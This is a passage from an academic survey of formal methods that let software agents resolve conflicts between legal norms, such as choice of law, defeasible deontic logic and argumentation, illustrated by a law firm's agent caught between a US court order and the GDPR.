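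Language models can work directly from legal texts. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger hurt in a car accident had suffered $750,000 in non-economic damages. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. In some versions the court sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place of the accident. In others it sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment treated that state as the one where both parties lived.

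GPT-5 chose the legally correct state's law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in about 52 per cent of their decisions. The judges applied the cap less often than the law required, perhaps because they thought it unfair to a badly injured person. Posner and Saran add that South Dakota's test gives judges some discretion, so some departures from the expected answer may not have been errors. All 200 runs were variations on one case, and the model was given the relevant law. They show that it applied two rules reliably, but they didn't test whether it could find or classify an unfamiliar issue.

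Ma, Lai and colleagues used a wider range of problems in *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025). Two graduate students in private international law invented 60 cases about jurisdiction in the EU, and a language model answered each three times. An answer had to match the students' conclusion, type of jurisdiction and legal provisions, and to state correctly whether it was conditional.

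| Help given to the model | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 40.6% |
| Relevant legal texts added | 53.3% |
| Fixed answer structure added | 56.1% |
| Automatic checks and one attempt at repair added | 79.4% |

The checks triggered 62 repairs, which corrected 40 answers and spoiled 3. Ma and colleagues used the same 60 cases to develop the collection of legal texts and the search tool, so results on new cases could be worse. Experts also found an answer that passed the checks but confused the jurisdiction of a country's courts with that of the courts in one city. Dung and Sartor's model handles these two kinds of jurisdiction in separate modules, which would make this mistake easier to detect.

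### Conflicts that remain after choosing a law

Dung and Sartor argue that private international law avoids conflicts between legal systems because the judge applies only the selected one. In *Logical Models for Private International Law*, Rotolo and Sartor (2024) accept this only in part. They imagine an Italian court applying American law to a contract with a public body. The body's official acted in good faith but failed to perform the contract. American law might make the official liable when the Italian constitution does not. An Italian judge cannot ignore the constitution, so the two laws still conflict. Mandatory domestic rules also apply whatever law the court has chosen.

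Even if only one country's rule applies, the court has to interpret it. Rotolo and Sartor describe a paternity claim that a Cameroonian woman brought in Italy against an Italian man. Under Italian choice-of-law rules, Cameroonian law applied, and it required her to sue within two years after the man stopped contributing to the child's *entretien*, or support. On a literal reading, occasional support counts as *entretien*, but the equivalent Italian term means regular support. The choice of Cameroonian law does not settle whether an Italian judge may use the Italian constitution to interpret the word. Rotolo and Sartor conclude that courts still need ways to rank and revise norms.

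### The records case

Suppose that the court in the records case is American, the data protection rule is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the law firm keeps the record in Italy. If the American court decided that Italian law governs the disputed contract, it would use Italian law to decide who owes money, but it would still use its own procedure to order evidence. The Italian data protection authority would apply the GDPR whatever law governed the contract. States usually apply their own procedural, regulatory and criminal law without asking whether another country has a closer connection.

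A judge avoids the conflict by applying one legal system, but the agent answers to two authorities that each apply their own. A top module for the American court would return O_u p and O_u ¬r, and one for the Italian authority would return O_e (¬p ∨ r), with no higher module to choose between them. Proposals that AI agents should obey the law also lack a way to choose between two states' laws when both apply.

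Some laws do address such clashes. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, EU authorities may recognise or enforce a foreign order to disclose personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article leaves open the regulation's other grounds for transfer, including Article 49, which permits some transfers that are necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. If the lawsuit requires the unredacted record, this exception might remove the conflict between the court order and the data protection rule. If a redacted copy would be enough, the unredacted transfer is not necessary and the conflict remains.

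American courts approach the question from the other side. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987), people injured in a plane crash in Iowa sought documents from the aircraft's French manufacturers. The manufacturers objected that French law made it a crime to supply them outside the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which courts collect evidence for one another. The US Supreme Court held that the convention was optional and that the French law did not remove an American court's power to order production. It pointed to five factors relevant to comity, the respect that courts show for other countries' laws and interests:

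- how important the documents are to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether there is another way to obtain it;
- how far refusing would harm important US interests, or complying would harm those of the country where the information is located.

The agent could use these factors to prepare a lawyer's objection. The request is for one named record, and that specificity favours production, while the possibility of a redacted copy favours the client. But the factors have no weights, so a program cannot calculate the result. The court that applies them also belongs to one of the countries whose laws conflict, and the GDPR still applies to the firm if that court upholds its order.

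The CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018, sets a more definite procedure for some criminal investigations. It requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. A provider ordered to disclose the contents of communications has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change the order if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a qualifying foreign government. A government qualifies if it has an agreement with the United States under the act, as the United Kingdom does, and its own law gives providers similar opportunities to object.

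The court may then cancel or change the order only if disclosure would break the foreign law, the customer meets the same conditions and the interests of justice require it. It considers both governments' interests, the likely penalties for the provider, the customer's connections with the United States and other ways to get the data. While the request is pending, the provider must preserve the data but generally does not have to hand it over. This gives the provider a lawful way to wait, which Cyc's policy of suspending judgement could not. The procedure would probably not help the law firm because it is not a communications or cloud provider, but the act leaves ordinary comity arguments available in other cases.

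Even if someone could choose a single context to govern the records request, the choice might remove too much. The agent would get a decision, and no arbitrary obligation would follow, but it would lose every duty that only the rejected contexts impose, including undisputed ones. For example, if the profession's context were rejected, the agent would still have to keep the log, because all three contexts require it, but would lose a duty to notify the client that came only from the profession. Choosing the law separately for each issue, as Satoh and colleagues' program does, reduces this loss.

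The method also affects what the agent should record. Rossi does not break Italian law by paying the full €20,000, because Italian law does not govern the contract. But a firm that obeys the American court may still violate the GDPR, and its agent has to keep any such violation on record.

### Professional and cultural norms

The American Bar Association's Rule 8.5, a choice-of-law rule for lawyers, works because the states regulate the same profession and have disciplinary authorities that can apply it. Different professions lack that common basis.

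Norms that do not come from a state can still apply if a state or the parties recognize them. Dung and Sartor point out that in Italy a Catholic marriage has the same legal effects as a civil one, but church courts decide under canon law whether it is valid. Businesses can agree to have private arbitrators settle their disputes under non-state rules. Dung and Sartor suggest that online marketplaces could likewise agree which marketplace decides a dispute between their members, and under whose rules, without writing a common rulebook. Markovich makes a similar suggestion for AI systems that affect people with different moral codes.

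There is also no agreed way to classify conflicts between customs. The two sides in the gift example disagree about whether the gift is a courtesy, so applying a rule for "courtesies" would already favour one of them. A firm could avoid that problem by choosing according to place and telling its agent to follow the host's custom at meetings. The agent would then know what to do, but the rule would rest only on the firm's authority, and the guests might still take offence. The firm would also need something like a public policy exception, so that the agent did not break anti-bribery law by following a host's custom.

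## Ranking norms and allowing exceptions

Choosing a single legal system can remove duties that nobody disputes. Defeasible deontic logic avoids this by keeping the rules from every source and comparing only those that conflict.

### The test a conclusion must pass

A theory in defeasible logic has five parts, according to *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012):

- *Facts* are statements the program takes as certain, such as "a court has ordered production of this record".
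- *Strict rules* have no exceptions, as in "every court order is a legal document".
- *Defeasible rules* do have exceptions. Cats typically eat birds, for example.
- *Defeaters* can block a conclusion but cannot support one.
- The *superiority relation* specifies which of two conflicting rules is stronger.

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, extended the logic to obligations and permissions, leaving out strict rules for simplicity. A rule is applicable if the program has established all its conditions. Unless the facts already settle the matter, the program concludes that an action is obligatory only if two things are true:

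1. At least one applicable rule makes the action obligatory.
2. Every rule for the opposite is either inapplicable or weaker than some applicable rule for the action.

The rule that creates an obligation does not have to defeat an opposing rule itself, because another rule on the same side can do so. If the program shows that an obligation fails the test, any rule that depends on that obligation no longer applies.

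Governatori and colleagues prove that no action is both obligatory and forbidden in the logic, provided that the facts do not conflict and the ranking has no cycles. The logic therefore does not derive both O p and O ¬p, the two premises needed to prove deontic explosion. It is also fast, with running time proportional to the size of the theory.

### The records case with and without a ranking

A rule in this logic can require an action or its opposite, but it cannot require "withhold the record or redact it". Someone has to rewrite the data protection rule, for instance as "if you must produce the record, redact it". The disputed norms then become four rules:

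- u1: if there is a court order, O p.
- u2: if there is a court order, O ¬r.
- b1: if the record belongs to a client, O ¬p.
- e1: if the record contains personal data and O p holds, O r.

Each context also has a rule requiring the log.

u1 supports producing the record and b1 opposes it. Without a ranking, neither is stronger, so the program concludes neither O p nor O ¬p. It does conclude O l, because no rule opposes keeping the log. Because the program does not conclude O p, e1 does not apply, and nothing else opposes the court's ban on redaction.

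If b1 ranks above u1, the confidentiality duty passes the test. The agent must withhold the record, leave it unredacted and keep the log. If u1 ranks above b1, the agent must produce the record. e1 then applies and conflicts with u2 over redaction.

| Ranking | Produce the record? | Redact it? | Keep the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No conclusion | Must not | Must |
| Confidentiality (b1) above the court order (u1) | Must not | Must not | Must |
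| Court order (u1) above confidentiality (b1) | Must | No conclusion | Must |

The duty to log holds in every row, so the method protects undisputed duties well. But the result in the last row depends on one way of rewriting the data protection rule. The rule could equally have become "if you must not redact the record, do not produce it". That version would count directly against production, and ranking the court above confidentiality would no longer be enough to make production obligatory.

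The method does less well at keeping track of the losing norm. When b1 wins, u1 remains in the rulebook and the proof shows what defeated it. But the program also concludes that the agent is not obligated to produce the record, so under the program's conclusions withholding it violates no norm, though the court would disagree. A developer would need to store the defeated rules along with the verdict.

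### Whether a stalemate creates a permission

Without a ranking, a sceptical reasoner reaches no conclusion about whether to produce the record, because b1 is an unanswered objection to producing it and u1 to withholding it. Choosing either option would mean assuming a ranking.

The reasoner may still need to determine whether the agent is *permitted* to produce the record, because other rules can depend on that. For example, a firm might require its agent to notify the client whenever the agent is permitted to produce a record. Lawyers and logicians distinguish *strong* permission, which is explicit in a norm, from *weak* permission, which exists because no contrary obligation applies.

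Governatori and Mullins consider three possible answers when two norms conflict and nobody can rank them: both options are permitted, neither is, or the law has a gap. They choose the first. They reject the second because it would make everything the person did illegal, and they think it reasonable to treat a legal system as consistent, since real systems have principles for resolving conflicts. They reject the third because a judge has to decide whether any further rule applies.

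*Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori, 2024) uses an example based on the rescue ship Sea Watch 3 to show why it matters whether conflicting norms create a permission. Maritime law requires a ship near a vessel in distress to help it, but in 2019 the Italian government banned Sea Watch 3 from rescuing migrants in waters off the Italian coast. Governatori's example adds a maritime rule that a ship permitted not to help must alert the authorities and keep clear. A crew that alerts the authorities but stays nearby therefore breaks the law if the conflict creates a permission not to help, but not otherwise.

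Governatori proves that several standard methods of defeasible reasoning do not produce weak permissions from such conflicts. One considers each consistent outcome separately and keeps only the conclusions that all the outcomes share. One outcome requires the ship to help and the other forbids it, so they share no permission. *Deontic Argumentation* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2025) presents a method that permits both options.

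The argument about judges does not easily apply to an agent, because an agent can refer the question to someone else. If the agent reported that producing the record was "permitted", a lawyer might reasonably think that confidentiality did not prevent it. The agent could apply the notification rule and still report that the permission results from two rules blocking each other.

### Higher authority, later date, greater specificity

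Agents can rank conflicting norms using three traditional legal principles. *Lex superior* gives priority to the norm from the higher authority, *lex posterior* to the later norm, and *lex specialis* to the more specific one. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) explains that designers of multi-agent systems commonly apply all three in turn until no conflicts remain.

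The principles can disagree. Suppose a 2010 statute requires clinics to report cases of one disease, and a 2020 statute forbids them to disclose any medical information. The ban should prevail if the newer law takes priority, but clinics should report if the more specific law does. Lawyers often presume that a later general law leaves an earlier special one in place, but a legislature can override that presumption. In the Sea Watch case, the decree was newer, but maritime law came from a higher authority. An Italian tribunal ruled that maritime law prevailed, although scholars disputed what the ship should have done.

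Specificity is also harder to apply than it sounds. The decree named one ship, so it looks more specific than a duty on all ships. But it applied whether or not anyone was in distress, so neither norm covers only a part of the other's cases. In Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, a norm overrides another on grounds of specificity only if it passes three tests:

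1. The two norms require incompatible things.
2. The overriding norm's condition implies the other's condition, but not the reverse.
3. The overriding norm's condition is compatible with obeying the other norm.

The norms "do not eat with your fingers" and "if you are served asparagus, eat with your fingers" pass all three tests, so the asparagus rule is a true exception. The third test excludes pairs such as "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently". The norm about killing gently applies only after someone has broken the norm against killing, so it does not excuse the killing.

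Parent also describes two ways a logic can mishandle exceptions. Some logics rank possible situations from best to worst and call an action obligatory if it happens in all the best ones. If a firm forbids disclosing client records unless a court orders it, such a logic implies that courts ought not to order disclosure. The best situations contain no disclosure, and the best situations with a court order do contain it, so the best situations contain no court orders. Other logics avoid this result by dropping the general ban, which leaves no rule against ordinary disclosures. Parent instead ranks situations separately by how good and how normal they are. A firm that discloses a record under a court order then does no worse than one that never receives an order, and the general ban remains in force.

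### Arguments that defeat other arguments

Argumentation systems represent the same reasoning as a network of arguments that attack one another. Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret built one that corresponds to a variant of defeasible deontic logic. In the records case, the argument from the court order to O p and the argument from confidentiality to O ¬p attack each other. A third argument extends the first through e1 to reach O r. Because this third argument depends on O p, the confidentiality argument attacks it too.

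A cautious method called *grounded semantics* first accepts the arguments that nothing attacks. It then adds any argument that the accepted ones defend, and repeats this until no more can be added. Without a ranking, it accepts only the arguments for keeping the log. It reaches no conclusion about redaction, because the argument for O r still attacks the court's ban even though that argument's first step is in dispute.

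Defeasible logic did conclude that the agent must not redact the record. Governatori and Rotolo (2023) trace this kind of difference to two policies on unresolved conflicts. Standard defeasible logic *blocks* ambiguity, so a disputed obligation has no further effect, while grounded semantics *propagates* it, so anything that depends on that obligation is disputed too. Propagation seems safer here because a lawyer may still decide that the agent should produce the record, and redaction would then matter a great deal.

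Under a ranking, only some attacks count as defeats, because an attack from a weaker argument fails. If b1 is stronger than u1, the confidentiality argument defeats the argument for production and, with it, the argument for redaction, which depends on production. The agent must again withhold the record and leave it unredacted.

Arguments are harder to rank when they use several norms. Da Costa Pereira, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Handling Norms in Multi-agent Systems by Means of Formal Argumentation*, give the example of someone invited to a party. The most important instruction comes from the person's mother, who says not to drive after drinking. The second most important comes from a best friend, who says to drive to the party, and the least important comes from an acquaintance, who says to have a drink there.

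The argument against driving combines the acquaintance's instruction to have a drink with the mother's instruction not to drive after drinking. If an argument is as strong as its last step, this one has the mother's authority and defeats the friend's instruction to drive, so the person drinks and does not drive. If an argument is only as strong as its weakest step, this one has the acquaintance's authority and loses, so the person drinks and drives. Neither method selects driving sober, which would disobey only the least important instruction. Because the same ranking can support opposite decisions about driving, a developer has to choose how the program compares chains of norms as well as how it ranks single ones.

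Van Berkel and Straßer (2025), in *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts*, point out that most formal systems do not model how different types of conflict interact. Their Deontic Conflict Calculus covers dilemmas, exceptions based on specificity, and contrary-to-duty obligations. It generates arguments that represent conflicts as attacks, which give rise to several kinds of obligation, including ideal ones and sub-ideal ones that apply when the ideal is not met.

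The records case could involve all three types of conflict. The court order and the confidentiality duty form a dilemma. If the agent withholds the record, it may then have a contrary-to-duty obligation to explain itself to the court. The explanation might reveal confidential information, and a more specific professional rule might allow the firm to reveal some of it for that purpose. Ranking confidentiality above the court order would settle the dilemma but not the other two conflicts. The agent also has to treat those two differently, because a general rule is suspended when an exception applies but an order stays in force after it is violated.

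### Instructions that change over time

Olson and colleagues designed their 2024 calculus for agents that follow a person's changing wishes. The calculus distinguishes what the person said from what the agent infers the person now wants. Obligations follow the closure rule, so someone who must help cook vegetables must help cook. Prohibitions extend from the general to the specific, so a ban on cooking vegetables is also a ban on cooking peppers.

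The order of instructions can change the result. If someone says "do not cook vegetables" and later "help me cook vegetables", helping becomes an exception and the rest of the ban remains. If the ban comes second, it cancels the earlier request completely, even though the request was more specific.

Olson and colleagues call *lex specialis* a "red herring". They argue that when the more specific norm wins regardless of which came first, the norms did not conflict. For example, "you must cook" and "you cannot cook vegetables" are compatible because the person can cook something else. This argument is convincing for one person's instructions, since the latest one is usually the best guide to what that person wants, but less so for statutes, because a legislature that passes a broad privacy law may not have considered every reporting duty already in force.

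Olson and colleagues (2026) use a related set of rules to constrain an agent's plans. Before carrying out a plan that shares someone's information, the agent has to prove that the person considers the sharing permissible. The designer also chooses a default for actions the person has never mentioned. A permissive default suits harmless actions such as walking, and a prohibitive one suits sharing private information.

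SocialBot, a dialogue agent, answered correctly in all 1,536 synthetic conversations used to test it. In one, Plato tells it not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say", because neither instruction is a special case of the other and the prohibition takes precedence where they overlap. This shows that the rules work as designed, but the test covered only one action, sharing preferences, and the agent never had to weigh one person's norms against another's.

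If we treated the court and the profession as one person giving instructions, the rules would let the agent produce the record, because the court's order came after the general duty of confidentiality and would count as an exception to it. But if the profession reissued its rule the next day, the same act would become forbidden, although the relevant law had not changed. The guard rails also turn every obligation into a permission, so they can stop the agent from disclosing a record it should keep confidential, but never make it produce one when a court orders it to.

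### When nobody can rank the sources

All three legal principles work best within a single legal system. *Lex superior* requires a hierarchy that includes both authorities. A later norm shows a change of mind only if it comes from the body that issued the earlier one, or from a body that can overrule it. A specific norm is most plausibly an exception if its author had the power to limit the general one. None of these conditions holds between an American court and the EU legislature, between two professions, or between two sets of customs. This is the main objection to resolving conflicts between contexts by ranking norms. A developer can always write "b1 is stronger than u1", but the agent's answer then rests on the developer's authority. Olson and colleagues left the merging of norms from different institutions to future work.

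One reply is that a source can limit its own norms, as the legal profession does with its exception for court orders. In defeasible deontic logic, this exception becomes a permission to produce the record, b2, which the profession ranks above b1. Any stronger rule for production can defeat b1, even one that only permits it. Once b1 is defeated, u1 passes the test and production becomes obligatory, although nobody has ranked the court above the profession. An agent should therefore look for exceptions within each source before looking for a ranking between sources. This doesn't help if neither source makes an exception, as in the original records case.

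A firm can also adopt a ranking as its own policy. This is reasonable where the firm is free to choose, as with gifts at a first meeting, but the policy cannot release the firm from a court order. For some pairs of laws, a choice-of-law rule may provide a ranking with more authority than the firm's own.

A third reply is to rank only the sources that are comparable and leave other conflicts open. Glavaničová and Pascucci (2020) developed a logic that does this in *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts*. They apply it to Sophocles' Antigone, whose city forbids her to bury her brother while the gods require it. Earlier logics by Kulicki and Trypuz offered three verdicts on the burial: forbidden (the pessimistic verdict), obligatory (the optimistic one) or neutral. Glavaničová and Pascucci object that the neutral verdict makes her dilemma resemble deciding whether to take a walk, and gives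 nobody a reason to fix the norms. In their logic, each source classifies an action as obligatory, forbidden, neutral or conflicting. If one source is preferable to the other, its classification prevails. If the city and the gods are not comparable, the burial remains "conflicting".

With unranked sources, this logic handles the records case well. It classifies producing the record as conflicting and keeping the log as obligatory. If only the profession requires the agent to notify the client, that duty survives too. But once one source ranks above another, their combination requires exactly what the preferred source requires. Ranking the court above the profession would resolve the conflict over the record, but it would also remove the undisputed duty to notify the client, merely because the court order does not cover it.

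Ranking individual rules avoids this loss, because a stronger rule defeats only the rules that oppose it. The superiority relation does not have to rank every pair, so the agent can leave u1 and b1 unranked and report to a lawyer that they block each other. If the lawyer decides that one should prevail, the agent can add that ranking with the lawyer's name and reasons. The court can then see who decided to override its order.

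## How rule-based systems perform on real laws

Rankings and exceptions are useful only after someone has written the norms in a form a program can run. In 1985 the Logic Programming Group at Imperial College London did this for the British Nationality Act, and Marek Sergot and colleagues published the program in 1986. Tiscornia, in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming Workshop at the ICLP 94 Conference*, counts it among the first and best-known projects of its kind and lists later Italian, Dutch, German and Japanese ones.

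The act suits this treatment because much of it already consists of conditions. Someone born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time, a parent is a British citizen or is settled in the country. A newborn found abandoned there counts as having such a parent unless somebody shows otherwise, so this rule is defeasible. But a parent is "settled" only if "ordinarily resident", and the act does not determine who is ordinarily resident in every case. A program can apply the rule correctly and still give the wrong answer because a person misjudged whether the parent is ordinarily resident.

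Misreading a term in this way is an error of interpretation. An encoding error happens earlier, when the person writing the program leaves out a rule or misstates it. The program may also wrongly resolve a conflict between two correct rules. These errors need different remedies, but a test that checks only whether the final answer was right can't distinguish between them.

An encoding also goes out of date. A Belgian decree of May 2018 on property purchase tax abolished or changed 13 of the 42 articles in one chapter and added 5 more. An agent still running the old encoding would follow norms that no longer existed.

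### Turning articles of law into rules

In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) encoded articles of the Italian Criminal Code on property offences and crimes against the person. They used answer set programming, in which a solver looks for sets of statements, called answer sets, that satisfy all the rules and contain only what the rules support. A program can have one answer set, several or none. Under one of the encoded rules, taking something by applying force to the object is theft by snatching. If the force also amounts to violence against the victim, the offence becomes robbery.

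Which offence applies depends partly on how closely the object was attached to the victim's body, and the law doesn't provide a scale for that. Dovier and colleagues wrote a rule that allows several levels of attachment, so the solver returns a separate answer set for each. If a photograph then shows a gap between a handbag and its owner's waist, the user adds that fact and the solver eliminates some of the answer sets. This is a good way to handle a vague term because the judge can see which decisions are possible and what each depends on. A program with one fixed level would have presented the encoder's guess as the law.

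Answer set programming tolerates contradictions less well. If two rules without exceptions contradict each other, the program may have no answer set, and the solver then answers no questions, like a multi-context system without an equilibrium. Some other legal programs use s(CASP), a tool that works backwards through the rules from the user's question. Dovier and colleagues object that it can return an answer even when the program as a whole has no answer set. That could help an agent that has to keep its log whatever the court and the profession disagree about, as long as something else checks the rules for contradictions.

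Their system also learns rules from past verdicts. It marks each of these rules, because in Italy an earlier judgment can guide a court but does not become part of the code. A user can then see whether a conclusion rests on the articles alone or also on past judgments. An agent that had to rank conflicting rules would need the same information.

Dovier and colleagues wrote the articles into the program by hand and discussed the legal terms with experts, partly because they found that language models missed nuances in legal language. In their example, ChatGPT had to encode the idea that an object is held tightly to the victim's body. It produced one rule under which adherence is tight if the thief establishes control of the object, and another under which the thief establishes control if there is physical adherence. Together, the rules make every physical adherence tight, so they fail to capture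 the intended distinction.

This is a single output from an unnamed version of ChatGPT, so it does not show how often current models make such mistakes. The two rules are valid code, so a syntax check would not have found the problem. Asking the solver for a case of loose adherence would have found it, because the rules make such a case impossible. Automatic checks raised the pass rate considerably in Ma and colleagues' test on EU jurisdiction, and checks on the consequences of a translated rule seem worth adding to any system that lets a model write the rules.

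The programming language also limits what an encoder can express. Robaldo and Pozzato review programs that check whether data complies with legal rules. One uses OWL 2, a language for defining classes of things, to check privacy policies against the GDPR. OWL 2 keeps the computation manageable, but the program cannot represent a norm that a stronger norm overrides, so an encoder would have to write every exception into the general rule in advance.

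Robaldo and Pozzato's system uses RDF, a standard format for linking data on the web. A 2023 comparison of legal reasoners by Robaldo and others found that only a few could process RDF directly, while the rest needed a translation that would be too slow for very large collections of data. The new system reports conflicts that ranking the norms can't resolve, including some that depend on physical facts. Suppose drivers must pay £3 at the meter where they park, the meter in Sketty accepts only cash, and a new law forbids paying in cash. Nobody can park in Sketty and obey both norms, although the norms are compatible where meters take cards. If councils published data about their meters, a program could find every affected street before the law took effect. The examples are invented, so they test what the system can represent, not how accurately people can encode real statutes in it.

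### A robot that follows a rulebook

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these errors separately. Its laws are also invented, but the researchers could compare every legal conclusion with what happened in the simulation.

A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, from one cell to the one opposite. The centre cell is off limits. If a sign turns yellow, the robot must first take the cube to a checkpoint. The sign then turns green, which allows the cube into the centre, or red if the cube has already been there. The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, with the green sign's permission ranked above the general ban. Before each push, the robot predicts where the cube will end up and discards pushes that it predicts would break the rules.

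Over 400 runs, this robot kept every part of the cube out of forbidden cells 64.7 per cent of the time, 5.9 times as often as one that ignored the rules. A version that received the cube's true position from the simulator complied in 93 per cent of runs. Most of the violations therefore came from mistakes about the cube's position rather than from the legal reasoning. In 68 of the 129 decisions where the rules required the robot to take the cube out of the centre, the cube wasn't there. Treating the cube as slightly larger than it was, to allow for such mistakes, raised compliance to 88.7 per cent.

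The law-abiding robot's score also depended on what counted as entering the centre cell. Waldner and colleagues scored the same 400 runs under four interpretations of that rule.

| What must stay out of the centre | Compliance along the whole path | Compliance when the cube is at rest |
|---|---|---|
| The middle of the cube | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Every part of the cube | 65.5% | 83.3% |

The gap between the strictest and the most lenient reading is 32.3 percentage points, about as large as the effect of the robot's perception errors. All four readings fit the rule's wording. A law firm's agent would face the same kind of choice in deciding whether a record is "produced" when the agent uploads it, when the court's clerk opens it, or when the other side receives a copy. No one could interpret the agent's compliance figures unless the firm recorded which reading the agent used.

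The rulebook contains one deliberate conflict. A red sign requires the cube to be in the centre, the general rule still forbids it, and neither rule has priority. The reasoner concludes that being in the centre and staying out are both permitted, which is the answer Governatori and Mullins prefer in such cases. Another rule requires the cube to stop moving whenever both are permitted, and the cube stopped in all 1,311 decisions where that rule applied. Stopping is suitable for a cube with no deadline, but in the records case it would mean withholding the record, which is also what happens when Cyc reaches no conclusion.

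In a separate experiment, a new rule took effect partway through each run and required the cube to return to its starting cell. When the rule took effect, the cube was in the centre in 152 of the 400 runs. In 112 of those, it had been there lawfully, under a permission that the change cancelled. The robot moved the cube out by the next time step in 114 of the 152 runs. An agent's records should show when each norm was in force, because otherwise a later reader could mistake the 112 lawful cases for deliberate violations.

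Legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds. With a rulebook this small, legal reasoning is fast enough to check every action.

### Running two countries' laws on the same events

All of these programs apply one rulebook at a time. Tests that apply two countries' laws to the same events seem much rarer, and the most detailed come from one group, which includes Tingting Li, Tina Balke, Marina De Vos, Julian Padget and Ken Satoh.

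*Detecting Conflicts in Legal Systems* (Li, Balke and colleagues, 2013) describes each legal system as a state that changes as events happen. The state lists what people are permitted, obliged and legally empowered to do, along with facts such as whether a contract is in force. Some rules give a physical act its legal meaning, so that signing a paper in front of two witnesses might count as making a contract. Other rules update the state. To find conflicts, the program gives two legal systems the same series of events and looks for a fact that is true in one state and false in the other at the same moment.

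Each system has its own copy of every fact, just as O_u p and O_b ¬p have different subscripts, so that a fact can be true in one system and false in the other. When only one system recognises an event, the program adds an empty step to the other's timeline so that it always compares the two at the same point in the story.

The test case adapts Dung and Sartor's example of a dispute between a British software supplier and an Italian customer. The customer must pay €1,000 by a deadline or owe €10,000 in compensation. It pays only €500, which causes €5,000 of damage, and the supplier demands the full €10,000. The judge in the example reduces the compensation to €5,000 under Article 1384 of the Italian Civil Code, the rule on excessive sums. The British rules in the program contain nothing similar, so they leave the compensation at €10,000. The program reports this single disagreement as two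 conflicts, one for each figure.

The program works as its designers intended, but its encoding of British law is doubtful. English courts have long refused to enforce a clause that punishes a breach instead of compensating for it. A leading 1915 judgment, *Dunlop v New Garage*, gives the example of a clause that makes someone who fails to pay a sum owe a larger one. An English court would therefore probably refuse to award the €10,000 and make the supplier prove its loss, which might well come to the same €5,000. In that case the two legal systems would reach the same result by different routes, and the reported conflict would come from a rule missing from the encoding. Conflict detection can't reveal this kind of error, because the program compares only the encodings of the laws.

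Li and colleagues also assume that somebody has already matched the terms of the two systems, so that "compensation" means the same thing in both. Lifting rules do this matching, which takes legal judgement. If the match is wrong, the program could miss a real conflict or report one that does not exist.

### Facebook between EU and US law

A later case study includes laws that affect each other. Li, Balke and colleagues (2013), in *Legal conflict detection in interacting legal systems*, introduced it, and Li (2014), in *Normative Conflict Detection and Resolution in Cooperating Institutions*, developed it in detail. The US National Security Agency (NSA) asks Facebook's Irish subsidiary for users' data. There are three sets of rules:

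- Facebook permits sharing if the user agrees or if it trusts the organisation that asks, and it trusts the NSA.
- EU privacy law treats the sharing as an export of data, which it permits only if the recipient will protect the data adequately.
- US surveillance law treats it as data collection, which it permits and requires if a security agency asks and the data is of interest for surveillance.

Bridge rules connect EU law, US law and Facebook's own rules. A request to Facebook counts as a request to export data under EU law and as a request to collect it under US law. Each law can then change what Facebook's rules permit or require.

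Li distinguishes a *weak* conflict, in which one system permits an act that another does not, from a *strong* one, in which one system requires an act that another does not permit. A *derived* conflict arises when a system receives opposite instructions about its own rules, for instance when US law grants Facebook a permission while EU law withdraws it.

In the test, the NSA asks for data about two users, Bob and Alice. Facebook asks both for consent and shares both sets of data even though only Alice agrees. Bob's data is of interest for surveillance, and the NSA has not guaranteed its protection. The program reports 12 weak, 5 strong and 3 derived conflicts about Bob's data. Most of these 20 reports repeat a disagreement at successive moments, so the total is a poor measure of how badly the laws clash. The strong conflict ends when Facebook hands over Bob's data, because that fulfils the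 American obligation. The program then records a violation of EU law, and keeping that record is one of the method's strengths.

It also records that sharing Alice's data violated both EU and US law, although Alice had agreed. The encoded EU rule mentions protection but not consent, whereas the EU directive then in force allowed transfers to which the person had unambiguously consented. The program found a US violation because it treats whatever a legal system does not permit as forbidden, and none of its US rules permitted sharing Alice's data, since she was of no interest for surveillance. The distinction between ¬ist(c, p) and ist(c, ¬p) is meant to prevent this mistake of treating a missing permission as a prohibition.

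The conflict over Bob depends on how the law is interpreted. Li and colleagues note that the Irish data protection authority had recently ruled that Facebook was not breaking EU law. The authority relied on Safe Harbour, a European Commission decision of 2000 under which certified American companies counted as giving adequate protection. The EU's Court of Justice declared that decision invalid in 2015, in a case that began with a complaint about Facebook. The encoding uses a single fact to represent whether the data has adequate protection. That fact was true under the regulator's 2013 reading, so there was no conflict on this point. The researchers made it false, and the court's later reasoning supports their choice. An agent that uses such a fact should store who decided it and when, because the rest of the case follows from it.

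### Rewriting the rules until they agree

Li's program can also propose changes to the laws that remove a conflict. The user ranks the legal systems, and the program edits only the lower-ranked one. Each edit adds a condition to a rule or deletes one. The program looks for a solution with one edit, then two, and so on until it finds one.

Li ran the Facebook case with both rankings and got opposite results.

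| Ranking | What the program changes | What happens to Bob's data |
|---|---|---|
| US law above EU law | EU law now permits sharing when the data is of interest for surveillance, even without adequate protection | Facebook may share it |
| EU law above US law | US law now permits and requires sharing only when the data will have adequate protection | Facebook may not share it |

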